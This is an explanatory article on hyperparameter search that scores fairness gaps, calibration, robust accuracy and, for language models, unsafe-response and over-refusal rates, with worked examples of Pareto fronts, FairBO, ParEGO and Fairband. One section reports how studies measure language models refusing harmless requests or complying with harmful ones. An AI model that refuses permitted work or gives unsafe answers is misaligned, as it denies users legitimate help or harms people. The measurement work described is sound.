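# Adding fairness, robustness and safety metrics to hyperparameter optimization

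## Hyperparameter search and the metrics added to it

Hyperparameter optimization (HPO) is the automated search for good hyperparameters, the settings in machine learning that are fixed before training starts. Examples are the learning rate (how much a model changes in response to each error), the depth of a decision tree, and the strength of regularization, a penalty that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. An ordinary search trains a model under many combinations of settings and keeps the combination with the lowest error on data held back from training.

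Researchers have extended such searches to score other properties, such as whether a lender's model approves two groups of people at similar rates, whether its predicted probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur, or how well it performs on altered inputs. For language models, they may count how often the model helps with a harmful request or declines a harmless one. Researchers use these scores either as limits that a model must meet or as further objectives to trade off against error.

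### How a search trains and scores

A configuration is one complete choice of hyperparameter values, usually written $\lambda$. Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2024), in *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, describe the search as two nested steps. A learning algorithm $A$ takes the training set $\mathcal D$ and a configuration and produces a model $h_\lambda$. A metric $\mathcal M$ then scores that model on a separate validation set $\mathcal V$, and the search looks for the configuration with the best score:

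$$\min_{\lambda\in\Lambda}\ \mathcal M(h_\lambda,\mathcal V)\qquad\text{where}\qquad h_\lambda=A(\mathcal D,\lambda)$$

Here $\Lambda$ is the set of configurations that the search may try. Each score requires a full training run, which makes the search slow. Training ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on a small image collection took more than two hours on one rented cloud machine, so trying a hundred configurations there would take more than a week.

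*Machine Learning* (2025), a lecture note, describes random search, the simplest method that works well. The user chooses a probability distribution over hyperparameter values. The computer draws configurations from it, trains a model with each and keeps the configuration whose model has the lowest loss on the validation set. More elaborate methods use the results so far to choose which configurations to try next.

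Tuning can change which method looks best. Franceschi and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment in which Yogatama and colleagues trained a classifier to tell positive from negative product reviews. They tuned seven hyperparameters of logistic regression, a simple linear method, including which word sequences it counted and the strength of regularization. The tuned model reached 91.56% accuracy. Two convolutional neural networks, then the leading method, reached 91.58% and 92.22%.

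The validation set has to differ from the training set because a complexity penalty can only worsen the fit to the training data. If the search chose the penalty by the training objective, it would always pick the smallest value available, which would defeat the penalty's purpose.

The validation set cannot give an unbiased estimate of the winning configuration's error, because the search chose that configuration for scoring well on it. Suppose fifty configurations all have a true error of 0.10, and each is measured on a validation set of 1,000 examples with independent random error. The lowest measured error will be about 0.08, so a developer who reports it will understate the model's true error. To avoid this, the developer can hold out a third portion of the data, the test set, and use it once, after the search has ended. *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*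 (Karl, Pielok and colleagues, 2022) warns that test data can also leak in less obvious ways, for instance when someone fills in missing values using statistics from the whole dataset before splitting it. The same caution applies to every metric below, since a search that selects for a small fairness gap also favors configurations whose gap was underestimated by chance.

### Fairness gaps

Most fairness metrics in this literature compare a rate between two groups. For example, a lender's model approves or rejects 100 applicants from each of two groups, $a$ and $b$. In group $a$, 80 would repay, and the model approves 60 of those and 5 of the 20 who would default. In group $b$, 50 would repay, and the model approves 30 of those and 10 of the 50 who would default.

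The statistical parity gap, which other authors call the demographic parity difference, compares approval rates. Write $\hat Y=1$ for an approval, $Y=1$ for an applicant who would repay, and $G$ for the group:

$$\big|P(\hat Y=1\mid G=a)-P(\hat Y=1\mid G=b)\big|$$

The lender approves 65% of group $a$ and 40% of group $b$, so the gap is 0.25. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, made two objections to this measure. First, a lender can reach a gap of zero by approving qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as the percentages match. Second, the measure penalizes a perfect predictor when repayment rates differ between the groups. In the example, a model that approved exactly the people who would repay would have a gap of 0.30, larger than the lender's 0.25.

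Their alternative, equal opportunity, looks only at people who would repay. The equal opportunity gap is the difference between the groups' true positive rates:

$$\big|P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=1,G=a)-P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=1,G=b)\big|$$

The lender approves 75% of the good payers in group $a$ and 60% in group $b$, a gap of 0.15. Equalized odds is stricter: the false positive rates must match as well, meaning the share of eventual defaulters whom the model approves. Formally,

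$$P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=y,G=a)=P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=y,G=b)\quad\text{for } y=0 \text{ and } y=1$$

The lender's false positive rates are 25% and 20%, a gap of 0.05. A perfect predictor always satisfies both conditions. But Weerts, Pfisterer and colleagues (2023) point out in *Can Fairness be Automated?* that the metric relies on the recorded outcomes being correct, so it preserves any bias in them.

Because equalized odds involves two gaps, a search needs a rule for combining them. *Fair Bayesian Optimization* (Perrone, Donini and colleagues, 2021) places a limit on each gap. *FairBalance* (2021) uses the average of the two differences, together with the equal opportunity difference. In the lender's case, the average of 0.10 is within a limit of 0.12, but the true positive gap of 0.15 exceeds it. If the average keeps the signs of the differences, it can be zero even when both gaps are large, because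 an advantage on one rate cancels a disadvantage on the other.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies, so that of all the predictions it makes with 80% confidence, about 80% turn out right. Measuring this exactly on finite data is impossible, since confidence is a continuous number and few predictions share the same value. The usual estimate, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts $N$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence and compares the accuracy in each bin with the average confidence there. *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, writes it as

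$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|b_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(b_m)-\mathrm{conf}(b_m)\big|$$

where $|b_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$. Suppose a model makes 100 predictions at 90% confidence and gets 80 right, then 100 at 60% and gets 60 right. The first bin is off by 0.10 and the second by nothing, so the ECE is 0.05. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) made this its main measure, and *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) still works with the same binned definition.

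Expected calibration error (ECE) depends on how predictions are binned. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) distinguishes bins of equal width from bins that hold equal numbers of predictions, and treats ECE as an estimate of the true calibration error, which cannot be computed directly. With a single bin, overconfident and underconfident predictions cancel out, so ECE is only the difference between average confidence and average accuracy.

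A low ECE also does not make a model useful. If it rains on 30 of every 100 days, a forecaster who predicts the same 70% chance of dry weather every morning has an ECE of zero. A search should therefore include calibration alongside error, not in place of it. In 2022, Karl and colleagues knew of few attempts to tune configurations for good uncertainty estimates.

### Robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is accuracy under some kind of difficulty, and the word means little until the kind is stated. Adversarial accuracy is the share of examples that a model still classifies correctly after an attacker has altered them within a set budget. Karl and colleagues define it in effect as

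$$\mathbb E\big[\mathbf 1\{h(x^*)=y\}\big],\qquad x^*=\arg\max_{d(x',x)\le\varepsilon} L\big(h(x'),y\big)$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $y$ its correct label, $L$ the loss, and $d$ a distance between inputs. The indicator $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The attacker searches all inputs within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$ for the one on which the model does worst. In practice a tester runs a particular attack, which may miss the worst input, so the measurement can make the model look more robust than it is. The tester also chooses $\varepsilon$, and that choice may change how the model ranks against others.

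Worst-group accuracy involves no attacker. It is the accuracy on whichever group the model serves worst:

$$\min_{g}\ P(\hat Y=Y\mid G=g)$$

A model that is right for 97% of a group of 900 people and 60% of another group of 100 has an overall accuracy of 93.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60%. A model can close a fairness gap by getting worse for the better-served group, but this does not raise its worst-group accuracy.

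Other tests use shifted data. Effective robustness is a model's accuracy on the shifted data minus the accuracy expected there from an ordinary model that did equally well on the original data. In 2019, Pfisterer and colleagues added small random noise to the inputs and measured how much the loss changed. Researchers disagree on how closely these kinds of robustness are related. Karl and colleagues cite two 2019 studies, one that found robustness to common corruptions to be independent of robustness to attacks, and one that treated weakness to both as symptoms of one underlying problem. Until this is settled, a good score on one kind of robustness does not guarantee a good score on another.

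### Unsafe responses and over-refusals

For language models the added scores usually come in a pair. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, had two other language models act as judges and label each response as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer. The unsafe-response rate, which they call the harmful compliance rate, is

$$P(\text{unsafe answer}\mid\text{harmful request})$$

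and the over-refusal rate is

$$P(\text{refusal}\mid\text{harmless request})$$

Either rate alone is easy to minimize. A model can reach an unsafe-response rate of zero by declining every request, which gives it an over-refusal rate of one, or an over-refusal rate of zero by never declining.

Authors compute the two rates differently. *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (2026) reports the share of all responses that Llama-Guard-3-8B, a model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, labels unsafe. It counts refusals separately, to distinguish a model that is safe because it refuses from one that gives harmless answers. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) detects refusals without a judge model, by comparing the opening of each response with a list of stock refusal phrases. It counts a refusal when the similarity exceeds 0.6, regardless of the rest of the response. A response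 that opens with an apology and then helps in full therefore counts as a refusal, though a judge model might well label it a safe answer. Over-refusal rates are comparable only if the same detector produced them.

### Choosing among five configurations

When a search records more than one score, "best" can mean different things. Suppose a search tries five configurations and measures the validation error and fairness gap of each, where lower is better for both. The last three columns of the table give the error plus a weight $w$ times the gap.

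| Configuration | Error | Fairness gap | Sum at w = 0.05 | Sum at w = 0.3 | Sum at w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.1100 | 0.160 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.1145 | 0.137 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.1250 | 0.150 | 0.22 |
| D | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.1415 | 0.149 | 0.17 |
| E | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.1625 | 0.175 | 0.21 |

One configuration dominates another when it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. B dominates C because it has a lower error and a smaller gap, and D dominates E. Someone who cares only about these two scores has no reason to pick C or E. The remaining configurations, A, B and D, form the Pareto front. From A to B to D, the gap shrinks and the error grows, so the scores alone don't determine which of the three to choose.

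Constrained search settles it with a limit. It minimizes the error among configurations whose gap is at most some value $\delta$:

$$\min_{\lambda}\ \mathrm{error}(\lambda)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{gap}(\lambda)\le\delta$$

With $\delta=0.05$, only D and E qualify, and the search selects D because it has the lower error. With $\delta=0.09$, it selects B. Lowering $\delta$ to 0.08 switches the selection back to D and raises the error from 0.11 to 0.14.

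A weighted sum turns the two scores into one:

$$\min_{\lambda}\ \mathrm{error}(\lambda)+w\cdot\mathrm{gap}(\lambda)$$

The weight $w$ is the maximum number of points of extra error the developer will accept to remove one point of gap. In the table, A is the best choice at $w=0.05$, B at $w=0.3$ and D at $w=1$. The best choice changes from A to B at about $w=0.09$ and from B to D at $w=0.5$.

A weighted sum can also miss parts of a front. Suppose the search had found only A, D and a configuration F with an error of 0.12 and a gap of 0.12. F is on the front, but no weight selects it, because F beats A only when $w$ is above 0.25 and beats D only when $w$ is below about 0.22. A limit of 0.12 would select F.

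The five pairs of numbers came from the data, but the selection depended on a person, who decided how much error a smaller gap is worth by setting $w$ or $\delta$. Leaving the gap out is the same as setting $w=0$, which selects A. Perrone and colleagues prefer a limit where a law or regulation already names an acceptable level, as with the US rule of thumb that compares one group's selection rate with 80% of another's. Karl and colleagues point out that people often cannot state a sensible weight before they have seen the alternatives, and recommend computing the front first and letting experts choose from it. This moves that decision to the end of the search, but the choice of which gap to measure still comes earlier, and Perrone and colleagues say that a person has to make it too.

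Finished language models can be compared in the same way. Al Hasan and Biswas tabulate five models' results on OR-Bench, a set of prompts that tests refusals. Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.80% of harmless prompts and answered 0.16% of harmful ones unsafely, so it dominates Llama-3-8B, which scored 11.12% and 0.30%. It does not dominate DeepSeek-R1-7B, which refused only 0.26% of harmless prompts but answered 29.71% of harmful ones unsafely. Choosing between Qwen and DeepSeek therefore involves a trade-off on these two scores, though few developers would find the choice hard.

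Researchers hold three views on adding these metrics to hyperparameter search. Perrone and colleagues argue that tuning improves models, and report models that are both accurate and fair from changes to hyperparameters alone. Critics reply that every added score is a proxy that measures a property imperfectly, and that the search only gives developers more proxies to optimize. Weerts and colleagues see uses for such tools but warn that treating fairness purely as an optimization problem can have adverse side effects. Others would leave the search unchanged and adjust the finished model, as Hardt and colleagues did when they changed a trained predictor's decisions without changing its training. The three groups disagree on whether gains on validation data hold on new data, whether selecting a model on a metric is safer than training on that metric, whether better refusal and unsafe-response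 scores make language models safer, and who should set each metric's weight or limit.

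## How search methods handle several objectives

The scores of the five configurations compared earlier were already known. In a real search, each pair of scores requires a training run, so a method needs a rule for choosing which configuration to train next. If error is the only score, the rule aims for the lowest error. Adding a second score requires a definition of progress that covers both, and search methods differ mainly in that definition.

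### Random search

Random search needs no new rule for drawing configurations when there are several objectives, because it draws each one without using earlier results. This also lets a developer with fifty machines train fifty models at once. At the end, the search returns every configuration that no other one dominates or, if the developer has set a limit, the most accurate one within it. Random search wastes training runs when few configurations meet the limit. If 2% of them do, a hundred runs will yield two acceptable models on average.

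Random search is still hard to beat. *Multi-Objective Multi-Fidelity Hyperparameter Optimization with Application to Fairness* (Schmucker, Donini and colleagues, 2020) compared it with five specialized methods. The specialized methods usually did better on four artificial test functions. But when the methods were used to tune boosted decision trees on Adult (US census records used to predict income) and COMPAS (criminal defendants' records used to predict reoffending), random search found trade-offs of nearly the same quality after 80 configurations.

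### Bayesian optimization and expected improvement

Bayesian optimization uses the results so far to choose the next configuration. It begins with a few random configurations and fits a Gaussian process to their scores. This statistical model predicts a mean score $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for every untried configuration. The standard deviation is small near configurations already tried and large far from them.

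The search then ranks the untried configurations by a formula that combines both numbers. The usual one is expected improvement (EI), the average amount by which a new score would beat the best score so far, where a worse score counts as zero:

$$\mathrm{EI}=\sigma\,\big(z\,\Phi(z)+\phi(z)\big),\qquad z=\frac{\text{best}-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and $\phi$ is its density. Suppose the lowest error so far is 0.12. One untried configuration has a predicted error of 0.115 with a standard deviation of 0.005, which gives an EI of 0.0054. Another has a predicted error of 0.13, worse than the current best, but its standard deviation is 0.04, which gives it a higher EI of 0.0115. The search trains the second configuration, adds the result to its data, refits the Gaussian process and repeats until the budget runs out.

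Perrone and colleagues print the formula with $\sigma^2$ in place of $\sigma$ and with the sign of $z$ reversed. A program that used the printed version would favor configurations with a higher predicted error, so the form above is the one to implement.

Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues (2020) note in *A Bandit-Based Algorithm for Fairness-Aware Hyperparameter Optimization* that the time needed to refit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of results, so ten times as many results take about a thousand times as long to fit. This hardly matters when each training run takes hours and the search makes only a hundred of them. Gaussian processes also work poorly with settings that are categories, or that exist only when another setting has a certain value, so developers often replace them with random forests, which average many decision trees.

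### FairBO: a limit inside the search

FairBO, the method that Perrone and colleagues propose, adds a limit $\delta$ on the fairness gap. It fits another Gaussian process to the measured gaps and uses it to estimate the probability that an untried configuration will stay within the limit. The search trains the configuration with the highest product:

$$\mathrm{cEI}=\mathrm{EI}\times P(\mathrm{gap}\le\delta)$$

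Suppose the limit on the gap is 0.05 and the candidates are configurations P and Q. P has an EI of 0.010, but its predicted gap is 0.06 with a standard deviation of 0.02, so its probability of meeting the limit is about 0.3. Q has an EI of 0.006, but its predicted gap is 0.033 with the same standard deviation, so its probability is about 0.8. Multiplying EI by this probability gives 0.003 for P and 0.0048 for Q, so FairBO trains Q.

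Expected improvement (EI) is measured against the best score so far, which FairBO takes from the configurations that have met the fairness limit. There may be none at the start, so FairBO first ignores error and trains whichever configuration is most likely to meet the limit. Once it finds one that does, it switches to the product of EI and the probability of meeting the limit. The paper describes this first phase in its text but omits it from the algorithm listing. The phase matters most when acceptable configurations are rare. In one run on Adult, ordinary Bayesian optimization kept choosing accurate random forests whose fairness gap was too large, and it found no model that met the limit.

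With several limits, the method can multiply the probabilities of meeting each one. This assumes that the gaps vary independently, which is doubtful for the true positive gap and the false positive gap of one model. If the probability of meeting each limit is 0.5 and the two gaps always rise and fall together, the probability of meeting both is 0.5, but the product is 0.25. Perrone and colleagues also offer a version that avoids the independence assumption by recording only whether a configuration met all the limits, but this discards how far each configuration was from each limit.

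### ParEGO: a new weight in every round

A developer who has no limit in mind needs a spread of trade-offs. ParEGO, which Joshua Knowles published in 2006, gets one by changing the weights as the search goes on. Karl and colleagues describe its steps. The method first scales each objective to run from 0 to 1. In each round it draws a set of weights $\alpha_j$ that add up to 1 and turns the scaled scores $c_j$ of every configuration tried so far into one number:

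$$\max_j(\alpha_j c_j)+\rho\sum_j\alpha_j c_j$$

It then fits a Gaussian process to these numbers and trains a model with the configuration that has the highest expected improvement (EI). The constant $\rho$ is small (0.05 in the original version), so the largest weighted score dominates and the sum mostly breaks ties.

Using the largest score lets ParEGO reach points that a weighted sum misses. Configuration F, with an error and a gap of 0.12 each, was such a point between A and D. With both weights at 0.5 and the two objectives scaled over these three configurations, the numbers are:

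| Configuration | Scaled error | Scaled gap | Weighted sum | ParEGO score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.525 |
| F | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.515 | 0.290 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.525 |

Lower is better, so F has the worst weighted sum and by far the best ParEGO score. Real fronts also have such dents. In *Multi-objective Asynchronous Successive Halving*, Schmucker, Donini and colleagues (2021) found one between error and the statistical parity gap on the Adult dataset, which they gave as the reason weighted sums did poorly there.

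ParEGO still depends on how the objectives are scaled. Error has natural bounds, but training time and energy use do not, so ParEGO must estimate their ranges from the results so far. Karl and colleagues add that evenly spread weights do not always produce evenly spread configurations. However, a developer who cares mainly about error can focus the search by capping the weight of the gap.

Some hyperparameters affect error much more than they affect the gap, and others do the reverse. In *Dynamic Hyperparameter Importance for Efficient Multi-Objective Optimization*, Theodorakopoulos, Wever and Lindauer (2026) estimate which hyperparameters matter most under the weights ParEGO has just drawn, then search only those and hold the others fixed. They measure importance with Shapley values, which divide a gain among the hyperparameters that produced it. They report faster convergence on synthetic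 problems and on tuning benchmarks with a moderate number of hyperparameters.

### Hypervolume

Another way to define progress is to measure the whole front at once. The developer picks a reference point that is worse than any acceptable result, and the hypervolume is the region between that point and the front. With two objectives it is an area. Take the front A, B, D and a reference point with an error of 0.20 and a gap of 0.25. The area splits into three strips:

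- from error 0.10 to 0.11, only A counts, and the strip has an area of 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005;
- from 0.11 to 0.14, B has the smallest gap, and the area is 0.03 × 0.16 = 0.0048;
- from 0.14 to 0.20, D has the smallest gap, and the area is 0.06 × 0.22 = 0.0132.

The hypervolume is 0.0185. Suppose the search trains a configuration G with an error of 0.12 and a gap of 0.06. G dominates neither B nor D, but it dominates a region between them that they don't, which adds 0.02 × 0.03 = 0.0006 to the hypervolume. A dominated configuration such as C adds nothing.

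Expected hypervolume improvement (EHVI) applies EI to hypervolume. The search fits one Gaussian process per objective, computes how much each untried configuration would enlarge the hypervolume on average, and trains the one with the largest expected increase. It needs no weights on the objectives. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) uses this kind of Bayesian optimization to tune certified training, which produces neural networks whose resistance to small input changes can be proved.

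The choice of reference point acts like a weight, but is less visible. With the point above, A is the least valuable member of the front, because removing it would reduce the hypervolume by 0.0005, compared with 0.0033 for B and 0.0036 for D. Schmucker and colleagues placed the reference point at an error of 1 and a gap of 1 in their 2020 comparison. With that point, removing A would reduce the hypervolume by 0.008, removing B by 0.0033 and removing D by 0.0516, so B becomes the least valuable. Two research groups can therefore rank the same pair of algorithms differently if they choose different reference points.

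### Evolutionary search

Evolutionary algorithms keep a population of configurations and improve it over many generations. In each generation, the algorithm picks good configurations as parents, combines their settings, makes small random changes, trains models with the new configurations and discards configurations until the population is back to its original size. Only the selection step has to change when there are several objectives.

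NSGA-II, a method from 2002 that researchers still use as a baseline, selects in two stages. It first sorts the population into layers. The first layer contains every configuration that no other dominates. The algorithm sets that layer aside and repeats the test on the rest to get the next layer, until every configuration is in a layer. In the running example, the first layer is A, B and D and the second is C and E, so A, B and D all rank above C and E.

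Within a layer, NSGA-II favors configurations with few others nearby. It ranks the configurations at the two ends first. For each of the others, it adds up the distances between the two neighbors on each objective, and larger sums rank higher. Suppose a layer contains A, B, G and D, and each objective is scaled to the layer's range. A and D are at the ends. B lies between A and G and has a sum of 1.32. G lies between B and D and has a sum of 1.10. If only three can survive, NSGA-II drops G.

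This selection method needs no weights or Gaussian process and easily handles categories and dependent settings, but it requires training many models. A population of 40 over 25 generations means 1,000 training runs. At two hours each, as in the ResNet-50 example, they would take 83 days on one machine.

### Stopping weak runs early

Most configurations look poor long before training ends, so stopping them early saves compute. *Optimizing Hyperparameters with Conformal Quantile Regression* (2023) describes the basic method, successive halving, which trains many configurations on a small budget, keeps the best $1/\eta$ of them, multiplies the budget by $\eta$ and repeats. With many machines, this wastes time because each budget level has to wait for its slowest run. The asynchronous version keeps all machines busy by promoting a configuration as soon as $\eta$ results exist at its level, though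 it sometimes promotes one that would not have been in the top $1/\eta$ once every run had finished.

With successive halving, the developer must choose between trying many configurations on small budgets and trying few on large ones. Hyperband instead runs successive halving several times, varying the initial number of configurations and the budget for each. Fairband, by Cruz and colleagues, adds a fairness score to Hyperband. With $\eta=3$, its first run trains 81 configurations on 1.2% of the training data, then 27 on 3.7%, 9 on 11%, 3 on 33% and 1 on all of it. Four more runs start with 34, 15, 8 and 5 configurations on progressively more data. In total, Fairband tries 143 configurations and trains 206 models, using the budget of 24 full training runs.

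To decide which configurations continue, Fairband uses a weighted score:

$$o=\alpha\cdot\text{accuracy}+(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{fairness}$$

Both terms run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The developer can set $\alpha$ or let the algorithm compute it from the average scores of the models it has just trained:

$$\alpha=0.5\,(\overline{\text{fairness}}-\overline{\text{accuracy}})+0.5$$

If the models so far are fairer than they are accurate, $\alpha$ rises above 0.5 and accuracy counts for more. The developer doesn't have to choose a weight, but the algorithm still applies one. If fairness is one minus the gap, the five example configurations give an $\alpha$ of 0.516, which means accepting up to about 0.94 points of extra error for each point by which the gap shrinks. Fairband would then select D, although a developer with a different exchange rate might prefer B.

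The method assumes, as Cruz and colleagues state, that a configuration with a better trade-off on a small budget will keep its lead on a large one. Their results on a dataset of bank account fraud show one risk of this assumption, because the selected models became more accurate but less fair as weak configurations dropped out and the survivors trained on more data. A model that has learned little often treats everyone alike, so its fairness gap can be small at first and grow with training.

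Schmucker and colleagues tried two ways of ranking partly trained models. Their 2020 method scores each configuration under 100 random weight vectors and keeps the best result. With a simple weighted sum, this is close to the configuration's lowest value on any single objective. In the unscaled example, E ranks above A and B because its gap is 0.05, even though D dominates E. In 2021, they replaced this method with NSGA-II's sorting into layers. Within a layer, their best version repeatedly picks the configuration farthest from those already picked. Starting from A, it would pick D next, then B.

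One study compared weighted and sorting methods on 15,625 neural network designs whose error and prediction time were already known. The weighted methods concentrated on very fast networks and missed the slower, more accurate ones, while the sorting methods found both kinds. The choice of algorithm mattered less on the fairness task. With the statistical parity gap limited to 0.1 on the Adult dataset, all five variants of the study's new method reached a validation error between 0.164 and 0.167, and random search reached 0.166. The better algorithms found a fuller range of trade-offs between error and fairness, but a developer who only wanted the most accurate model within that limit would have gained almost nothing by using them.

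Early stopping can also use data subsets more selectively. In *Fair and Green Hyperparameter Optimization*, Candelieri, Ponti and Archetti (2022) use subsets to get estimates with less compute, and fit a separate Gaussian process for each objective on each data source. They merge a result from a subset into the main model only if it is close enough to the full-data model's prediction, by default within one standard deviation. EHVI then chooses the next configuration from the merged models. The method aims to save energy without relying on a subset that gives a misleading gap.

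Wang, Fan and Ng (2025) make the length of training part of the search in *A Trajectory-Based Bayesian Approach to Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization with Epoch-Aware Trade-Offs*. They point out that most methods compare models only at the end of training, although a useful trade-off may appear earlier. A model might have an error of 0.12 and a gap of 0.06 after ten passes through the data, then an error of 0.11 and a gap of 0.09 after fifty. Both versions belong on the front. Their algorithm predicts how the scores will change throughout training and stops a run when further training is unlikely to add a better trade-off.

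### Population-based training

The methods so far train each model with fixed hyperparameters. Population-based training changes them while the models train. Dushatskiy, Chebykin and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Objective Population Based Training*, extended it to several objectives. They train 32 models side by side and stop every two passes through the data to do the following:

1. Rank the models on validation data, by sorting them into layers and then by distance from those already ranked.
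2. Replace each of the bottom 8 with a copy of a randomly chosen model from the top 8, including both its weights and its hyperparameters.
3. Change the copies' hyperparameters to nearby values and continue training.

The whole search takes about as much compute as 32 ordinary training runs. It produces a set of trained models rather than hyperparameter settings for retraining them. Each model's hyperparameters may have changed during training, so a developer who retrains with only the final values may get a different model.

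For fairness, the researchers used Adult and CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs labeled for attractiveness, with gender defining the two groups. They added a penalty on the statistical parity gap to the training loss and tuned its strength in the search, whereas FairBO's test tuned only ordinary hyperparameters. For robustness, they trained image classifiers on two small-image datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with a loss that rewards stable predictions under attack. The search tuned how strongly the training procedure distorted the images, and the second objective was adversarial accuracy.

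The new method reached a larger hypervolume on every task than random search, multi-objective successive halving and population-based training with a single score. Single-score versions that selected on fairness alone produced mostly inaccurate models, and those that selected on accuracy alone produced models with poor adversarial accuracy. Combining the scores with random weights helped, but not as much as sorting the models into layers.

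Population-based training's advantage over successive halving was uneven. On the robustness tasks, successive halving led early because it finished some networks while population-based training was still working through all 32, but it was well behind by the end. On the tasks that used the statistical parity gap, successive halving covered the front slightly better on average, but its coverage varied widely between runs and most of its points were worse. The researchers ran the image tasks only five times each, and the main comparisons use the same validation data that guided the search. Population-based training also cannot choose between network architectures, because it has to copy weights between models.

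### The cost of another objective

Adding a fairness gap to the scores requires almost no extra training because, as Cruz and colleagues note, it can be computed from the same predictions as accuracy. Adversarial accuracy takes more computation because the tester has to attack every model.

Adding objectives mainly makes the search itself harder. A configuration dominates another only if it is at least as good on every objective, so domination becomes rare as objectives are added. If 32 configurations had independent random scores, about 4 would be non-dominated with two objectives, 9 with three and 15 with four. Real scores are usually correlated, which reduces these numbers. When many configurations are non-dominated, sorting them into layers gives little basis for choosing which to keep. NSGA-II has a further problem because it judges crowding by a configuration's neighbors on each objective,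 and these neighbors often differ between objectives. NSGA-III, from the same group, was designed for such cases.

ParEGO needs more sets of weights as objectives are added. If each weight can take the values 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, there are 11 possible sets for two objectives, 66 for three and 286 for four, and the search spends at most a few rounds on each. Adding objectives slows hypervolume methods more. According to Karl and colleagues, the time to compute EHVI grows slightly faster than the number of points on the front when there are two or three objectives. With six, it grows with the cube of that number, so doubling the points takes eight times as long. Even with few objectives, EHVI took about a hundred times as long per round as a simple random-weight version of ParEGO in the 2020 comparison by Schmucker and colleagues.

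Adding objectives enlarges the space of possible trade-offs, and training more models helps to cover it. When Dushatskiy and colleagues doubled the population from 16 to 32 models and again to 64, results improved more with three objectives than with two.

### A fixed limit or the whole front

A developer who already knows the acceptable value of a metric, for instance from a regulation, can set it as a limit, which leaves one fewer objective to optimize. Perrone and colleagues tuned random forests on the Adult dataset with a limit of 0.05 on the statistical parity gap. They compared FairBO with two methods that search for the whole Pareto front, one of them ParEGO, and gave each method the same number of training runs. The two methods found a better front overall, but FairBO found more accurate models within the limit because it had concentrated its runs there.

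The saving disappears if the limit changes. A developer who lowers it from 0.1 to 0.05 after a FairBO search may find few useful configurations below the new value. A search that already covers the front needs no retraining, as Schmucker and colleagues point out. Candelieri and colleagues argue that in many real settings nobody can name a suitable limit in advance. FairBO does even worse if no configuration can meet the limit, because the search never leaves its first phase and the developer learns little about what a slightly looser limit would have allowed.

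Some methods fall between the two. Karl and colleagues describe searches in which a person compares pairs of solutions, and the search uses the answers to concentrate on the preferred part of the front. This also helps when many objectives make the full front too large to cover. *Multi-objective Hyperparameter Optimization with Expert Priors* (2025) instead uses experts' prior beliefs. Other methods look for a "knee", a configuration where a small gain on either objective would greatly worsen the other. In the example, B is the closest to a knee. Moving from B to A lowers the error by 0.01 but raises the gap by 0.11, and moving from B to D lowers the gap by 0.06 but raises the error by 0.03.

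## The case that tuning alone can make models fairer and more robust

Adding fairness or robustness scores to a hyperparameter search helps only if the configurations it tries differ on those scores. Researchers who favor tuning argue that they differ widely, even among models of nearly equal accuracy. A search that uses only accuracy therefore often selects a less fair model when a fairer one is almost as accurate.

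These researchers also point out that little has to change in practice, since companies already tune hyperparameters before they deploy a model. Perrone and colleagues contrast this with methods designed specifically for fairness. Those methods usually work for only one family of models or one metric, need to know a person's group at the time of the decision, or randomize decisions, so that a lender could approve an applicant one day and reject the same applicant the next. A hyperparameter search treats the training procedure as a closed box, so it works with any model and any metric, and it needs group labels only for the data used to measure the gap between groups.

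### Equal accuracy, different gaps

Many different models can reach about the same accuracy on one task, which researchers call model multiplicity. Accuracy counts errors regardless of whom they affect. Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans, 500 from each of two groups, and 300 in each group would repay. Models U and V each approve 20 defaulters per group. U rejects 30 good payers in each group, while V rejects 10 in one group and 50 in the other. Both make 100 errors and are 90% accurate, but the equal opportunity gap, which is the difference between the groups' approval rates for good payers, is zero for U and 0.13 for V.

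There is less room for such differences when models are very accurate. With only 10 errors, the equal opportunity gap in this example could not exceed 0.03. But even a perfect model can have a statistical parity gap, such as the gap of 0.30 in the earlier lending example, and reducing that gap to 0.05 takes at least 25 wrong decisions among the 200 applicants. The multiplicity argument is therefore strongest on tasks where even the best models make many errors, because a developer can change whom the errors affect without adding many more.

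Perrone and colleagues trained random forests, boosted trees and neural networks to predict whether defendants would reoffend. They chose the models' configurations at random and plotted each model's accuracy against its fairness gap. One random forest had an accuracy of 0.69 and a gap of 0.13, and another had an accuracy of 0.67 and a gap of 0.04. Choosing the fairer forest would mean about 20 more wrong predictions per 1,000 defendants.

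Cruz and colleagues' 2020 paper on Fairband gives a similar example. They recast the Adult dataset as a task of choosing low-income people for a benefit program, and measured accuracy as precision, the share of the chosen people who are eligible. They measured fairness by comparing the true positive rates of men and women. Among thousands of models, one had 0.8% lower precision than the most precise model but scored 44.8% higher on fairness.

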